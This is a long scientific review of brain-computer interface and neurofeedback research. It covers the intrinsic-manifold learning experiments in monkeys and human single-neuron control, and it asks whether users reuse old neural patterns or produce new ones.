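On each day, the monkeys first used the fitted decoder and hit nearly every target in about a second. The researchers then changed the decoder for 600 trials with one monkey and 400 with the other. The monkeys had 7.5 seconds to reach each target. The researchers scored learning from 0, for no improvement after the initial drop in performance, to 1, for a full return to the earlier level.

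The analysis covered 42 sessions with within-manifold perturbations and 54 with outside-manifold perturbations. The monkeys generally regained good control in the within-manifold sessions but remained impaired in the outside-manifold sessions. When the fitted decoder was restored, performance was briefly worse after a within-manifold perturbation but usually not after an outside-manifold one. This difference in aftereffects was statistically clear in one monkey and only a trend in the other.

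Outside-manifold perturbations might have been harder for some more ordinary reason, and Sadtler and colleagues took steps to rule this out. They used activity from earlier in the day to predict how each of millions of candidate perturbations would affect the cursor. For within-manifold perturbations, they checked all 3,628,800 orders of the ten factors. They then chose perturbations that turned the cursor's initial direction by a moderate angle, typically between 20 and 44 degrees, and still let it move. As a result, both types initially reduced performance by about the same amount.

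The two types were also matched in the angle between the new decoder's weights and the old ones in the space of firing rates, and in how much the preferred directions of individual neurons would have to change. To estimate the change in preferred directions, the researchers calculated the smallest change in firing rates that would restore the original cursor velocities. Hand movements can't explain the difference either, because the monkeys hardly moved their hands in any session.

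A more serious problem was that the outside-manifold shuffles may have given the first monkey more possibilities to try before it found a solution. They involved 39 units on average, while the within-manifold shuffles involved only ten factors. For the second monkey, the researchers put the units into ten groups and shuffled whole groups. This made the number of possible shuffles the same for both types, and the monkey still learned the within-manifold perturbations better.

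These controls make a good case that the existing correlations between neurons limited the learning. The researchers discarded sessions in which the monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials with the new decoder. In the first monkey, this removed 9 of 48 outside-manifold sessions and 2 of 30 within-manifold ones. If the monkey gave up because it was failing, leaving those sessions out would make the outside-manifold decoders look easier to learn than they were.

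The monkeys did learn a few of the outside-manifold perturbations. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that they had underestimated the manifold and so classed some decoders as outside it that were really inside. Such mistakes would shrink the measured difference between the two types, so they can't have caused it. The large differences in difficulty among within-manifold perturbations are harder to explain. One monkey learned more when the initial drop in performance was larger. The other learned less when the drop was larger, but only with outside-manifold perturbations. The researchers speculate that difficulty motivated the first monkey and frustrated the second.

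A session of 600 trials lasts about an hour and a half even if the monkey fails every one. Sadtler and colleagues limited their conclusion to a timescale of hours and suggested that several days of practice might help.

### Learning outside the manifold over several days

Oby and colleagues tested this suggestion in a study published in 2019. A patent application based on the work, *Method of Incremental Training to Create New Patterns of Physiological Control Signals* (2021), describes the procedure. Two monkeys again controlled a cursor with about 90 units in motor cortex. The researchers chose an outside-manifold decoder as the goal, but had the monkeys approach it through a series of mixtures:

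$$W_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{fitted}} + \alpha\,W_{\text{outside}}$$

The monkey uses the fitted decoder at $\alpha = 0$ and the final decoder at $\alpha = 1$. Whenever the monkey succeeded often enough, the researchers gave it a mixture with a larger $\alpha$.

The monkeys improved gradually over several days, with some dips and rebounds. Learning reliably required both several days and intermediate steps. Monkeys that faced the final decoder for several days without the steps learned inconsistently, and the steps did not work when the researchers fitted them into a single day.

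Better control doesn't prove that the monkeys produced new patterns, since they might have found a more effective way to use the old ones. It is also hard to recognise a new pattern in a space with 90 dimensions, where even a long recording samples only a tiny part of what is possible. The researchers solved this by looking at the cursor. They took all the patterns they had recorded before learning, ran them through the final decoder, and noted the highest speed that any of them produced in each direction:

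$$s_{\max}(\mathbf{d}) = \max_{\mathbf{u}\,\in\,\text{old patterns}} \mathbf{d}\cdot W_{\text{outside}}\,\mathbf{u}$$

They called this the "neural speed limit". If the cursor later moves faster than $s_{\max}$ in direction $\mathbf{d}$, the monkey must be producing a new pattern. In the four-neuron example, the limit for moving at right angles to the diagonal is zero, so any movement in that direction requires a new pattern.

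Over days of training, the monkeys exceeded the limit for many targets, and the share of new patterns grew. Because the researchers knew the decoder's weights, they could also calculate how much each pattern helped move the cursor towards the target, and the new patterns accounted for part of the improvement. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* bases its report of a causal link between new activity and new abilities on this result.

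Only some of the new patterns lay outside the manifold. For some targets, the monkeys kept the old correlations but drove firing rates to unfamiliar levels, as when neurons 1 and 2 in the example rise together further than before. For other targets, they changed the correlations. "New" means only that a pattern had not been recorded before, so a monkey may have been able to produce it before training but had no reason to. The results did not depend on exactly how the researchers defined the speed limit, which slightly reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

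These findings also help explain the earlier success with the shuffled decoder. Ganguly and Carmena shuffled weights among neurons, the same operation as an outside-manifold perturbation. Their monkey practised for about two hours a day and did well from the third day on, by which time it had practised several times as long as the monkeys did in a single session in 2014. It also learned without intermediate steps. Its task may have been easier, with 41 neurons instead of 90 and ten seconds per trial, or the shuffle may have happened to be easy to learn. Nobody measured the manifold of those 41 neurons, so the monkey may not have had to leave it.

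### The order of the patterns

The intrinsic manifold describes which patterns of activity are available but not the order in which they can occur. A monkey's neurons might often go from pattern A to pattern B but never from B to A, even though both patterns are familiar. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), Oby and colleagues used a BCI to challenge monkeys to violate the natural time courses of activity in motor cortex, for example by going through a sequence of patterns in reverse.

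The monkeys could not produce the reversed sequences within a session of an hour or two. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural population activity is a one way highway* describes the results as evidence that neural activity has to follow specific sequences. Orsborn's (2025) commentary on the study, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, makes the narrower claim that the time courses cannot change *rapidly*. Training over days might loosen this constraint, since the manifold also looked like a firm limit until monkeys had several days to practise.

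A simple equation shows why a sequence would be hard to reverse. Write $\mathbf{x}_t$ for the activity of a network at one moment and $\mathbf{s}_t$ for the signals that reach it from elsewhere:

$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = A\mathbf{x}_t + B\mathbf{s}_t$$

The connections within the network, $A$, carry the activity forward from its present state, and inputs arriving through the connections $B$ can change its course. To run a sequence backwards, the inputs must cancel the effect of $A$ at every step and then push the activity the other way. Inputs that are weak or reach only some of the neurons may not be able to do this.

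### A model of what limits fast learning

In *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning* (2026), Gurnani et al. use a model based on this picture to explain the 2014 results. They trained simulated networks, whose units were connected to one another, to move a cursor to eight targets using continuous feedback about the distance and direction from the cursor to the target. They then gave the networks within-manifold and outside-manifold perturbations, built much as in the monkey experiment, and compared two ways of learning.

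When only their inputs could change, the networks behaved somewhat like the monkeys. After 200 trials of retraining, they had eliminated a median of 90% of their failures under within-manifold perturbations and 40% under outside-manifold ones. When their internal connections could change instead, the networks learned both types almost perfectly, unlike the monkeys. Changes to the inputs therefore seem to better explain what monkeys learn in one session.

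The recorded activity supports this, with one discrepancy. In about three quarters of within-manifold sessions, the monkeys' activity kept at least 90% of its original share of variation inside the manifold. The corresponding figure was 94% for networks that changed their inputs and 78% for those that changed their internal connections. The discrepancy is along the directions the fitted decoder used, where the variation changed by about 40% in the input-changing networks but by roughly 5 to 20% in the monkeys.

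In the four-neuron example, the activity of neurons 1 and 2 rises and falls together because they share an input. A monkey that can change only when it sends a signal down that input can quickly learn to use the pair for a different target, but it cannot separate the two neurons. To separate them, it needs either another input or a change in the connections, and changing the connections may be what takes days.

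The model also suggests why some within-manifold decoders are harder to learn than others. Gurnani et al. measured *controllability*, or how easily inputs can push the network's activity in a given direction, and how much the effect of feedback on the network had to change. Within each type of perturbation, the two measures together predicted 19% of the variation in learning speed and 30% of the variation in improvement. Geometric measures, such as the angle between the old and new decoders, did not predict any of this leftover variation. Most of the variation is unexplained even in the model, and nobody has yet made the same prediction for individual decoders in monkeys.

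The researchers also varied the number of channels that carried feedback into the network. With four channels, the networks had more trouble with outside-manifold perturbations than with within-manifold ones. With twelve, they learned both types about equally well, even though their activity during the original task had no more dimensions than with four. In the model, then, learning is limited by the directions that the inputs can reach, not by the manifold itself, though the two tend to coincide. If the same is true of monkeys, a decoder outside the manifold should be easy to learn whenever the inputs reach the right neurons, which might account for some of the exceptions in the 2014 data.

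The model leaves out the delay before a monkey sees the cursor move, and its retraining procedure does not realistically describe how synapses change. Its trial counts therefore don't translate into hours or days of practice.

### Hours, days and the meaning of "arbitrary"

The experiments disagree much less once the amount of practice is taken into account.

| Decoder | What the monkey had to do | Practice | Result |
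|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron driving wrist muscles (2008) | Raise and lower one firing rate | About an hour | 44 of 45 neurons worked |
| Shuffled weights for 41 neurons (2009) | Probably produce new combinations of rates | Several days | 94% correct from the third day |
| Within-manifold perturbation (2014) | Use familiar patterns for different targets | One session | Mostly learned |
| Outside-manifold perturbation (2014) | Produce new combinations of rates | One session | Mostly not learned |
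| Outside-manifold perturbation in small steps (2019) | Produce new combinations of rates | Several days | Learned |
| Reversed sequences (2025) | Produce familiar patterns in an unnatural order | One session | Not learned |

A monkey should be able to control a single neuron without producing a new activity pattern, as long as that neuron takes part in at least one familiar pattern. This would explain why the monkeys in the single-neuron experiments needed only an hour to use neurons with no tuning to wrist force. If an experimenter rewards the firing of neuron 1 in the four-neuron example, the monkey can use the familiar pattern in which neurons 1 and 2 rise together, because neuron 2's firing doesn't affect the reward. Within a session, monkeys probably learn within-manifold perturbations in a similar way, either by *reassociation*, which means attaching familiar patterns to different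 targets, or by re-aiming.

The decoders that monkeys have learned are therefore arbitrary in relation to movement. Their weights need not reflect what the neurons do when the arm moves, and the neurons need not be tuned to movement at all. But a decoder must still fit the way the neurons fire together, at least if the monkey has only a few hours to practise. Nearly all of the more than $10^{100}$ ways to shuffle 90 units lead outside the manifold, so a monkey would most likely fail to learn a randomly chosen one in an afternoon. The monkeys in the 2014 study never faced the hardest decoders, because the researchers had screened out those that looked too hard to use.

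Of the 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten factors, all but the fitted one give a wrong decoder. The screened sample suggests that monkeys can still master many of these wrong decoders within a session.

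## People who control a readout without knowing what it measures

Unlike monkeys, people can report what they are trying to do when they move a cursor. Some who learn to control a decoder's output turn out to have been thinking about something unrelated to what that output is assumed to represent.

Most of the evidence comes from *neurofeedback*, in which a person sees or hears a score computed from their own brain activity and tries to change it. The score may reflect a single neuron or a pattern across a brain region. Researchers have since adapted the method to language models, giving them scores computed from their own activations.

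### One neuron in the human brain

Fetz's single-neuron experiments have a close human counterpart. In *Volitional control of individual neurons in the human brain* (2021), Patel, Katz and colleagues worked with eleven people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted deep in their brains to find the source of their seizures. For each session, the researchers chose one neuron in the hippocampus, the amygdala or another region outside the motor system. The neuron only had to have a signal that stood out clearly from the noise and fire more than once every two seconds on average.

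The neuron's firing rate set the height of a red square on a screen, and the participant had to lift the square above a line and hold it there for half a second. The researchers told participants to do this by changing their brain activity but never suggested how.

Each trial ran until the participant succeeded, and a spontaneous burst of spikes would eventually lift the square to the line even if the participant had learned nothing. The 100% success rate is therefore not evidence of learning. Patel and colleagues instead looked for a rise in the neuron's average or peak firing rate over the session, and found one in 10 of 17 sessions. Seven of the eleven participants had at least one such session. The peak rate is imperfect evidence because the researchers raised the line when a participant did well, and reaching a higher line takes a higher rate. But in runs of at least 20 trials with the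 line fixed, the time to success also fell in the ten learning sessions and not in the others.

The control was quite specific. Of 116 other neurons recorded by the same bundles of wires, 101 showed no significant change in firing around the moment of success. In the learning sessions, the trained neuron became less correlated with its neighbours. One man failed with a neuron in his right hippocampus and succeeded with another in the same region.

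In an earlier experiment, *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons* (2010), participants saw two overlaid images and controlled their neurons by favouring one of them. Patel's participants had no such guide, and the researchers made no assumption about what the chosen neurons normally represent. People can also learn to control a signal without anyone knowing which neurons produce it. In *Volitional control of single electrode high gamma local field potentials*, three people with tetraplegia learned to control fast voltage fluctuations on one electrode in motor cortex, and in all but one session that electrode picked up no distinguishable spikes.

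### Enlarging a disc

*Decoded neurofeedback* replaces the single neuron with a classifier built to detect a particular mental state. *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (Cortese, Amano and colleagues, 2016) used it to test whether people's confidence in their judgements can change while their accuracy stays the same.

They first had to build the classifier. Seventeen people lay in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. They watched moving dots, judged whether the dots were drifting left or right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. The researchers trained a classifier on voxels in frontal and parietal cortex to separate high confidence (generally a rating of 3 or 4) from low confidence (1 or 2). It was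 a form of logistic regression, which computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of voxel $i$, $w_i$ its weight, $b$ a constant, and $p$ the estimated probability that the pattern belongs to a high-confidence trial.

Ten of the seventeen went on to training. The other seven could not or would not return, or their classifiers were not accurate enough. On each trial, the participant tried to change their brain activity in any way they liked and then saw a disc. The more closely the activity matched the target state, according to the classifier, the larger the disc and the more money the participant earned. Each person trained for two days with high confidence as the target and two days with low confidence as the target, in either order and at least a week apart. *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments*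 explains that participants in such experiments know they are getting neurofeedback but not what it measures or what it is for.

As with a cursor, many different patterns of activity produce the same disc. If two voxels have weights of 1 and −1, raising activity in the first has the same effect on the disc as lowering activity in the second by the same amount. Either can happen without the participant feeling confident.

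Participants reported strategies, such as counting, that showed no knowledge of the training's purpose. When the researchers asked them to guess whether they had trained for high or low confidence first, five were right and four were wrong.

Their behaviour nevertheless changed much as expected if the readout measured confidence. Participants repeated the dot task before and after each pair of training days, and their average confidence moved in the trained direction in 16 of 20 cases, nine out of ten for high confidence and seven out of ten for low. If each change had been a coin toss, 16 or more would match about 0.6% of the time. Accuracy didn't change. In a model that Cortese and colleagues fitted to the results, training for high confidence in the first week raised ratings by 0.37 points, and training for low confidence lowered them by about a third as much. Both kinds of training had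 about a fifth as much effect in the second week.

The evidence for the downward effect is weak. The effect was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.047), and only after the researchers scaled up the second-week changes to make up for their small size. Success in enlarging the disc on the second day correlated with the change in confidence when the target was high confidence (0.70), but hardly at all when it was low confidence (0.08).

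The experiment had no group with fake feedback, but the two directions of training serve as controls for each other. Participants earned about the same amount in each. If they had become more confident only because they earned money or expected to improve, both kinds of training should have raised their confidence ratings.

The change in ratings is therefore evidence that the classifier picked up something connected with confidence, which success with the disc alone could not show. It doesn't show that participants felt confident whenever the disc was large. Cortese and colleagues think the dots shown during training became associated with the trained pattern and later evoked it during the test, though they could not rule out that the pattern simply lingered. While a participant was counting, someone who read the disc as a report of the participant's state of mind would have wrongly thought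 the participant was sure of something.

*Real-Time fMRI in Neuroscience Research* describes an earlier experiment with a similar outcome. Shibata and colleagues trained people to produce the visual-cortex pattern for one of three striped images, tilted 60 degrees apart. The participants didn't know which image the pattern was for, but afterwards they perceived that image better than the other two.

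### Real feedback and sham feedback

Neurofeedback can also seem to work for reasons unrelated to the signal. Participants receive attention, spend hours practising concentration, and expect to get better. To separate these effects from the signal's, researchers give a control group *sham feedback*, which looks real but doesn't depend on the participant's own brain activity.

*Amygdala downregulation training using fMRI neurofeedback in post-traumatic stress disorder* reports a double-blind trial. The amygdala tends to be overactive in people with the disorder. After exposure to scripts based on their own traumas, 14 patients used real feedback to try to lower a signal from their amygdala, while 11 others unknowingly received sham feedback. Thirty days later, control over the amygdala had improved significantly more in the group given real feedback. Symptoms improved in both groups, but not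 significantly more with real feedback.

The patients may have learned to change a marker of the disorder without changing the disorder. The trial was also too small to be conclusive. With groups of 14 and 11 patients, it could reliably detect only a difference of more than about one standard deviation. But other studies have had similar results. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms*, which covers treatments for PTSD, found a moderate benefit of scalp-recorded neurofeedback over passive controls, such as a waiting list. None of the studies with an active control group found a benefit for symptoms at the end of treatment.

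Participants who notice that they can't control sham feedback may lose motivation. That should make real feedback look better by comparison, so it can't explain why real and sham feedback so often produce similar results. Weakening the decoder can make a sham more convincing. *Improving interference control without conflict exposure* trained the sham group's decoder on less than half of the data, which made it less accurate but kept the scores similar.

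Many studies have no sham group. *EEG-Based Neurofeedback in Athletes and Non-Athletes*, a review of scalp-recorded neurofeedback, found that 29% of studies used plausible but unrelated feedback and 6% used feedback with no connection to the participant's physiology.

### Spelling with two tones

*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a man in his thirties for whom this kind of training was the only way left to communicate. He had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the neurons that drive the muscles, and had lost all reliable control of his body, including his eyes. In March 2019, surgeons placed 64 electrodes in his primary motor cortex and another 64 in the supplementary motor area, a nearby region also involved in movement.

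The researchers first looked for signals of attempted or imagined movement, which most movement BCIs are assumed to decode. When the man tried to move his hand, tongue or foot, or imagined doing so, the recordings showed no consistent response. His neurons did respond when someone else moved his fingers. Eighty-six days after the operation, the researchers switched to neurofeedback.

The computer scaled the firing rate on each chosen channel to a number between 0 and 1, averaged these numbers, and turned the average $\bar{r}$ into the pitch of a tone in hertz:

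$$f = 120 + 360\,\bar{r}$$

The man heard a target tone at 120 or 480 hertz and tried to match it. Once he could do this, a high tone meant "yes" and a low tone meant "no". He spelled by answering "yes" or "no" as a synthetic voice offered groups of letters and then single letters.

The researchers could also invert a channel, so that more firing lowered the tone. Suppose a channel's range is 5 to 25 spikes per second, and scaled values above 0.7 count as "yes" and those below 0.3 as "no". If the channel fires at 20 spikes per second, its scaled value is 0.75 and the tone is 390 hertz, which counts as "yes". With the channel inverted, the same firing gives a value of 0.25 and a tone of 210 hertz, which counts as "no".

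The man could change the tone on his first attempt. He first matched a target on day 98 and began choosing letters on day 106. In the practice blocks before spelling, he was correct on 4,936 of 5,700 trials (86.6%). Each day, the researchers helped by picking channels whose firing already differed between high and low targets, and they often had to recalibrate during the day.

He tried to spell on 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44 of them, at about one character per minute. He asked for goulash soup, a beer and a higher headrest, and he invited his four-year-old son to watch a film with him.

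Three of the researchers judged what counted as intelligible, so they may have read some sense into noise. But *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*, a later paper on the same man, explains that he had to select and then confirm each group of letters and each letter. Random answers would hardly ever produce a whole word this way, let alone the request he spelled for a mixer to make soups with meat. On his first three days with the speller, he also correctly copied his own name, his wife's and his son's.

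The spelling shows that the man understood the task and could change the firing of a few neurons at will. It doesn't show that those neurons carried "yes" and "no" before the training, because the researchers chose which way each channel counted. It also doesn't show that they carried intended movement, and direct attempts to find such a signal had failed. He may have changed the firing by imagining the sound, by focusing his attention, or in some way he could not have described. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the sounds may have helped engage neurons in frontal areas. Most of the control came from one electrode in the supplementary motor area and its neighbours.

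A decoder built to read intended movement would have been useless to him, and anyone relying on one might have concluded that he could no longer control his cortex at all.

### Control as a skill

People who pick up a cup don't know which neurons in their spinal cord are driving the arm. They learned to use those neurons by seeing and feeling the results. Wolpaw (2007), in *Brain–computer interfaces as new brain output pathways*, argued that a BCI gives neurons in the cortex the role that motoneurons, the spinal cells that make muscles contract, normally have. Many parts of the brain, including the cerebellum and the basal ganglia, usually control the motoneurons together. With a BCI, these areas have to learn to control the recorded neurons instead. On this view, the user is learning a skill, and what the neurons did before practice is only the starting point.

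Wolpaw supported this view by comparing implants with scalp electroencephalography (EEG). An EEG electrode picks up the blurred activity of millions of neurons, so implants should have a large advantage if control depends mainly on reading an existing intention precisely. But the best EEG user reached targets in 1.9 seconds and hit 92% of them, while the best subjects in three implant studies took 1.5 to 2.2 seconds and hit 86 to 89%. Control was jerky and variable with both methods.

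The comparison involved different tasks, and later work has weakened it. Wolpaw expected the similarity to persist, but Chaudhary and colleagues note that a person with an implant has since written text by imagining handwriting. Recording quality seems to matter more than Wolpaw thought, though better recordings don't remove the need for practice.

An hour of practice may be enough to change the brain. Nierhaus, Vidaurre and colleagues (2019), in *Immediate brain plasticity after one hour of brain–computer interface (BCI)*, scanned 21 people before and after they used an EEG system by imagining movements of the right hand or feet. Another 19 used a visual speller, which detects the brain's response when the chosen group of letters flashes. The MRI signal from grey matter increased in both groups, in areas including sensorimotor ones in the first group and in visual and parietal areas in the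 second.

The experiment had no control group that spent the hour without a BCI, but the two groups' brains changed in different places, which fatigue or time in the scanner would not easily explain. It is less clear what the changes consist of. Nierhaus and colleagues note that early changes in such scans probably reflect different processes from the lasting growth that can follow months of training.

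In the movement group, 14 of the 21 improved significantly during the hour. The decoder was also adapting to them, so some of the improvement may have come from the decoder. But the brain rhythms for imagined hand and foot movements became easier to tell apart even without the decoder, which suggests that the users had changed too. The researchers excluded two of the group's original 23 members, who told them between runs that they had been trying to use eye movements instead of imagining limb movements.

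Many people never gain control. Nierhaus and colleagues put the share at about 30% for systems based on imagined movement, though decoders that adapt to the user have reduced it. For neurofeedback more generally, *How standardized are “standard protocols”?* cites a review by Alkoby and colleagues in which 16 to 57% of participants did not learn to regulate the signal.

Such failures are hard to interpret. In *Neurofeedback for Management of Musculoskeletal Pain*, a randomised trial, participants tried to change their alpha activity, a brain rhythm of roughly ten cycles per second. Alpha activity did not change significantly in either the trained or the control group. Several participants had concentrated on things like the speed of a movement, which earlier research suggests has no effect on alpha activity, so they may have chosen the wrong strategy.

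Patel and colleagues also suggest that their unsuccessful sessions may have required firing outside the intrinsic manifold, which would have taken more than an hour to learn. This is a guess, because they did not measure the manifold. Without that measurement, they also could not tell whether the people who succeeded had produced new activity or reused familiar patterns. Sakellaridi (2019) investigated that question in human parietal cortex.

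## New neural activity, or old activity put to new use

After a subject masters the swapped weights in the two-neuron example, recording a neuron outside the decoder can show whether A and B have changed or the subject is aiming in a different direction. Suppose the electrodes also pick up neuron C, which prefers rightward movement, as A does, but has no weight in the decoder. If the subject aims right to move the cursor up, C will fire most when the target is at the top. If A and B have instead changed independently of other neurons, C will still fire most when the target is on the right.

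### Three accounts of what changes

In *re-aiming*, the subject intends a different familiar movement. This can produce *reassociation*, in which familiar firing patterns go with different targets, though a change of imagined posture or effort might produce it too. In *individual-neuron learning*, each neuron adjusts its firing according to its own effect on the cursor, so the group could in principle produce patterns it has never produced before.

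| Account | What changes | Neurons outside the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Re-aiming | The movement the subject intends | Fire as they normally would for the substitute movement |
| Reassociation | Which familiar pattern goes with which target | Change along with the decoded neurons, because they belong to the same patterns |
| Individual-neuron learning | Each neuron's own response | Show no consistent change |

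Researchers cannot observe where a monkey is aiming, so they measure a neuron's preferred direction relative to the target on the screen. This measured direction can shift even if the neuron's relation to the intended movement stays the same.

### Decoding some of the neurons wrongly

In *Functional network reorganization during learning in a brain-computer interface paradigm*, Jarosiewicz, Chase and colleagues (2008) had three monkeys steer a cursor in three-dimensional virtual reality from the centre of an imaginary cube to its corners, using a population vector decoder with about 40 units. They then picked a quarter or half of the units at random and rotated the direction in which each one pushed the cursor by 90 degrees, so the decoder was correct only for the rest.

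If preferred directions are evenly spread, a movement at right angles to the axis of rotation is off by 18 degrees when a quarter of the units are rotated, and by 45 degrees when half are. Re-aiming to compensate shifts every unit's measured preferred direction equally. The ideal solution is to change only the rotated units, so that each fires for the direction in which it now pushes. A third option is to reduce the firing of those units.

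The monkeys put old neural activity to new use and also produced some new activity. Preferred directions shifted by an average of 6.4 degrees across all units when a quarter of the units were decoded wrongly, and by 18.9 degrees when half were. The wrongly decoded units shifted 4.6 degrees more than the others in the first case and 5.6 degrees more in the second, and their tuning became slightly shallower. Those units would have had to shift by 90 degrees to correct the error fully on their own. The extra shift disappeared once the researchers restored the original decoder.

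The timing also suggests re-aiming. In the first trials with the altered decoder, the correctly decoded units began to counteract the error only after about 400 milliseconds, by which time the monkey could have seen the cursor moving off course. After practice, they counteracted it from the start of the movement.

The small extra shift is harder to explain, because the monkey saw only the cursor and had no direct way of knowing which units were wrong. Jarosiewicz and colleagues offered two explanations. Each neuron might learn from random variations in its own activity, keeping those that were followed by a smaller error. Or the monkey might be changing more than the direction of its aim, for instance by imagining different arm postures, which would affect some neurons more than others. Recordings from neurons outside the decoder might have helped to decide between these explanations, but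 the analysis compared only units that fed it.

### A reversed rule in the parietal reach region

Hwang, Bailey and Andersen (2013), in *Volitional Control of Neural Activity Relies on the Natural Motor Repertoire*, examined neural activity outside the decoder. They recorded from the parietal reach region, where neurons mainly signal where a monkey plans to reach. This makes the effect of re-aiming easier to predict than in motor cortex, where neurons respond to a mixture of position, speed and force.

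Each session began with ordinary reaching. One of two opposite locations lit up for 0.3 seconds, and after a delay of about 1.3 seconds the monkey reached for it. The researchers chose one neuron that fired more during the delay for one location than for the other. In the next block, the neuron's firing during the delay replaced the reach and placed a cursor at one of the two locations. The monkey earned juice if the cursor landed where the light had been. At first the rule matched the neuron's natural firing pattern. Then the researchers reversed it, so the neuron had to fire more for the location that had originally evoked less firing.

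A monkey can satisfy the reversed rule by planning a reach away from the light. Neither monkey had ever done a task that required this.

To measure how far a neuron's preference had reversed, the researchers used an index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{a_1 - a_2}{p_1 - p_2}\right)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the neuron's average firing rates for the two locations under the natural rule, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are its rates under the reversed rule. For a neuron that fires at 10 and 30 spikes per second under the natural rule, the index is 0 if those rates stay the same under the reversed rule, 0.5 if it fires at 20 for both locations, and 1 if the rates switch to 30 and 10. An index above 0.5 means the neuron's preference has flipped.

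Monkey Y learned the reversed rule gradually over ten sessions with one pair of locations. The researchers then tried three new pairs and other neurons in 18 more sessions. With two of the new pairs, the monkey was over 80% correct in the first session. Its peak performance averaged 77% across all 28 sessions, and the index of the neurons that controlled the cursor averaged 0.85.

The untrained neurons, which had no effect on the cursor, tended to flip too. On successful trials, 74 of 124 had an index above 0.5, and the median was 0.70, compared with 0.38 on failed trials. If neurons learned individually, the index for untrained neurons should be near zero on both kinds of trial.

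Monkey G did much worse. It started close to 0% correct, presumably because it kept planning reaches to the light, then rose to about 50% and stalled. After 12 sessions and more than 5,000 trials, it was correct on only 57% of the last 1,000. Yet 22 of its 32 untrained neurons also had an index above 0.5 on successful trials.

That last result is weaker than it looks because neurons in the same area share much of their random variation. If a monkey performs close to chance, its successful trials are largely those on which the trained neuron happened to fire in the right way, and neurons that vary with it will seem to have flipped too. Monkey G's data show that the neurons rose and fell together, which counts against independent control, but they don't show that the monkey had a strategy. This objection applies less to Monkey Y, which succeeded much more often and had a median index well above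 zero even on failed trials.

A change in the display gives better evidence about monkey G. The researchers kept the reversed rule for the neuron but moved the cursor to the opposite location, so that after a correct trial it appeared where a monkey planning a reach away from the light would be aiming. Monkey G then reached a stable, high level of performance within six sessions. If the monkey had been training the neuron through reward alone, moving the cursor should have made little difference, because the neuron still had to do the same thing. It would make a big difference if the monkey was looking for the right place to aim.

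Monkey Y's quick success with new neurons and locations suggests the same. A monkey that has learned to plan the opposite reach can use that plan with any neuron in the area, but one that has learned to control an individual neuron would have to start again with the next.

Hwang and colleagues also tried to make re-aiming harder. They rewarded monkey Y only when one neuron kept its natural preference and a second neuron reversed its own. The monkey exceeded 80% in 9 of 14 sessions, averaging 91% in those nine. Re-aiming can produce this result, even though it looks like separate control of two neurons. Suppose the lights are on the right and left, neuron 1 prefers right, and neuron 2 prefers a direction 60 degrees anticlockwise from right. A plan to reach 60 degrees clockwise from right raises neuron 1 above its average and lowers neuron 2 below its own. The opposite plan lowers neuron 1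 and raises neuron 2. The monkey can use the first plan for the right light and the second for the left.

In all nine sessions, the researchers found two ordinary reach directions whose planning activity matched the neurons' activity. When the trained neurons signalled one of these directions, the untrained neurons signalled the same one on 30% of trials, compared with 28% in ordinary reaching and about 12.5% expected by chance with eight possible directions.

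The experiment used at most two trained neurons at a time. A subject can easily set the rates of two cosine-tuned neurons by re-aiming in a plane, varying the direction and strength of the intended movement, as long as the neurons' preferred directions don't lie on one line. A third neuron's rate then follows from the other two. A test that re-aiming cannot solve would need a rule that no familiar movement satisfies.

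### A participant who could report her strategy

*Intrinsic Variable Learning for Brain-Machine Interface Control by Human Anterior Intraparietal Cortex* (Sakellaridi, Christopoulos and colleagues, 2019) reports such a test with a woman whose arms and legs were paralysed and who had electrodes in her parietal cortex. The researchers asked her to try to move only her right wrist. After each trial, she told them which way she had tried to move and anything else she had done.

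The first task used a single neuron and two targets, one up and one down. Under the natural rule, the participant was correct on 89% of trials. When the rule was reversed, she kept attempting movements towards the target, tried making them faster, and was correct on only 21%. Near the end of the first block of the third session, she reported that attempting a movement in the opposite direction worked best. From then on, she was correct on 84% of trials.

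The neural recordings matched her report. In the sessions after her discovery, 91 untrained neurons responded differently to the targets under the natural rule, and 80 of them flipped their preference under the reversed one. That is a much larger share than in monkey Y, partly because the researchers counted only neurons that were tuned in the first place.

She averaged 78% over 15 sessions with two neurons and a rule that some other pair of wrist directions could satisfy. The researchers then set a rule that no direction of wrist movement could satisfy, and she failed to learn it.

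We would expect this result if she could only re-aim, but she trained for about an hour, and Sakellaridi and colleagues accept that longer training might have produced new activity. They had also told her not to switch to another part of her body. This made her reports easier to interpret, but it ruled out other familiar movements, such as wiggling her toes, that might have produced the right firing.

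### A fixed repertoire in motor cortex

Golub and colleagues looked for reassociation in motor cortex in 2018. They analysed 48 sessions from three monkeys, including the two in the 2014 study. The sessions used within-manifold perturbations, which monkeys can mostly learn in a session. A monkey could adapt to such a perturbation in several ways. It could produce new patterns inside the intrinsic manifold that drive the cursor faster through the new decoder. It could modulate its activity more strongly along factors whose effect on the cursor had weakened, and less strongly along the others. Or it could keep its old patterns and use them for different targets.

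For each solution, the researchers calculated the best activity it allowed, given realistic firing-rate limits and noise. They then measured how far the patterns at the monkeys' best performance were from those produced before the decoder changed. The full set of patterns had hardly changed, as reassociation predicts, but the patterns for individual targets had changed a lot. Reassociation also correctly predicted how long the monkeys would take to reach the targets. They ended up slower than with the familiar decoder, although new patterns would have made them faster.

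Perhaps the monkeys had no reason to go faster, since a slow success earned the same water as a quick one. The set of neural activity patterns did not change more in sessions where the monkeys had more to gain from changing it. There was a faint tendency towards better-placed patterns in the sessions with the most learning, so the monkeys may have produced some new patterns as well as reusing old ones.

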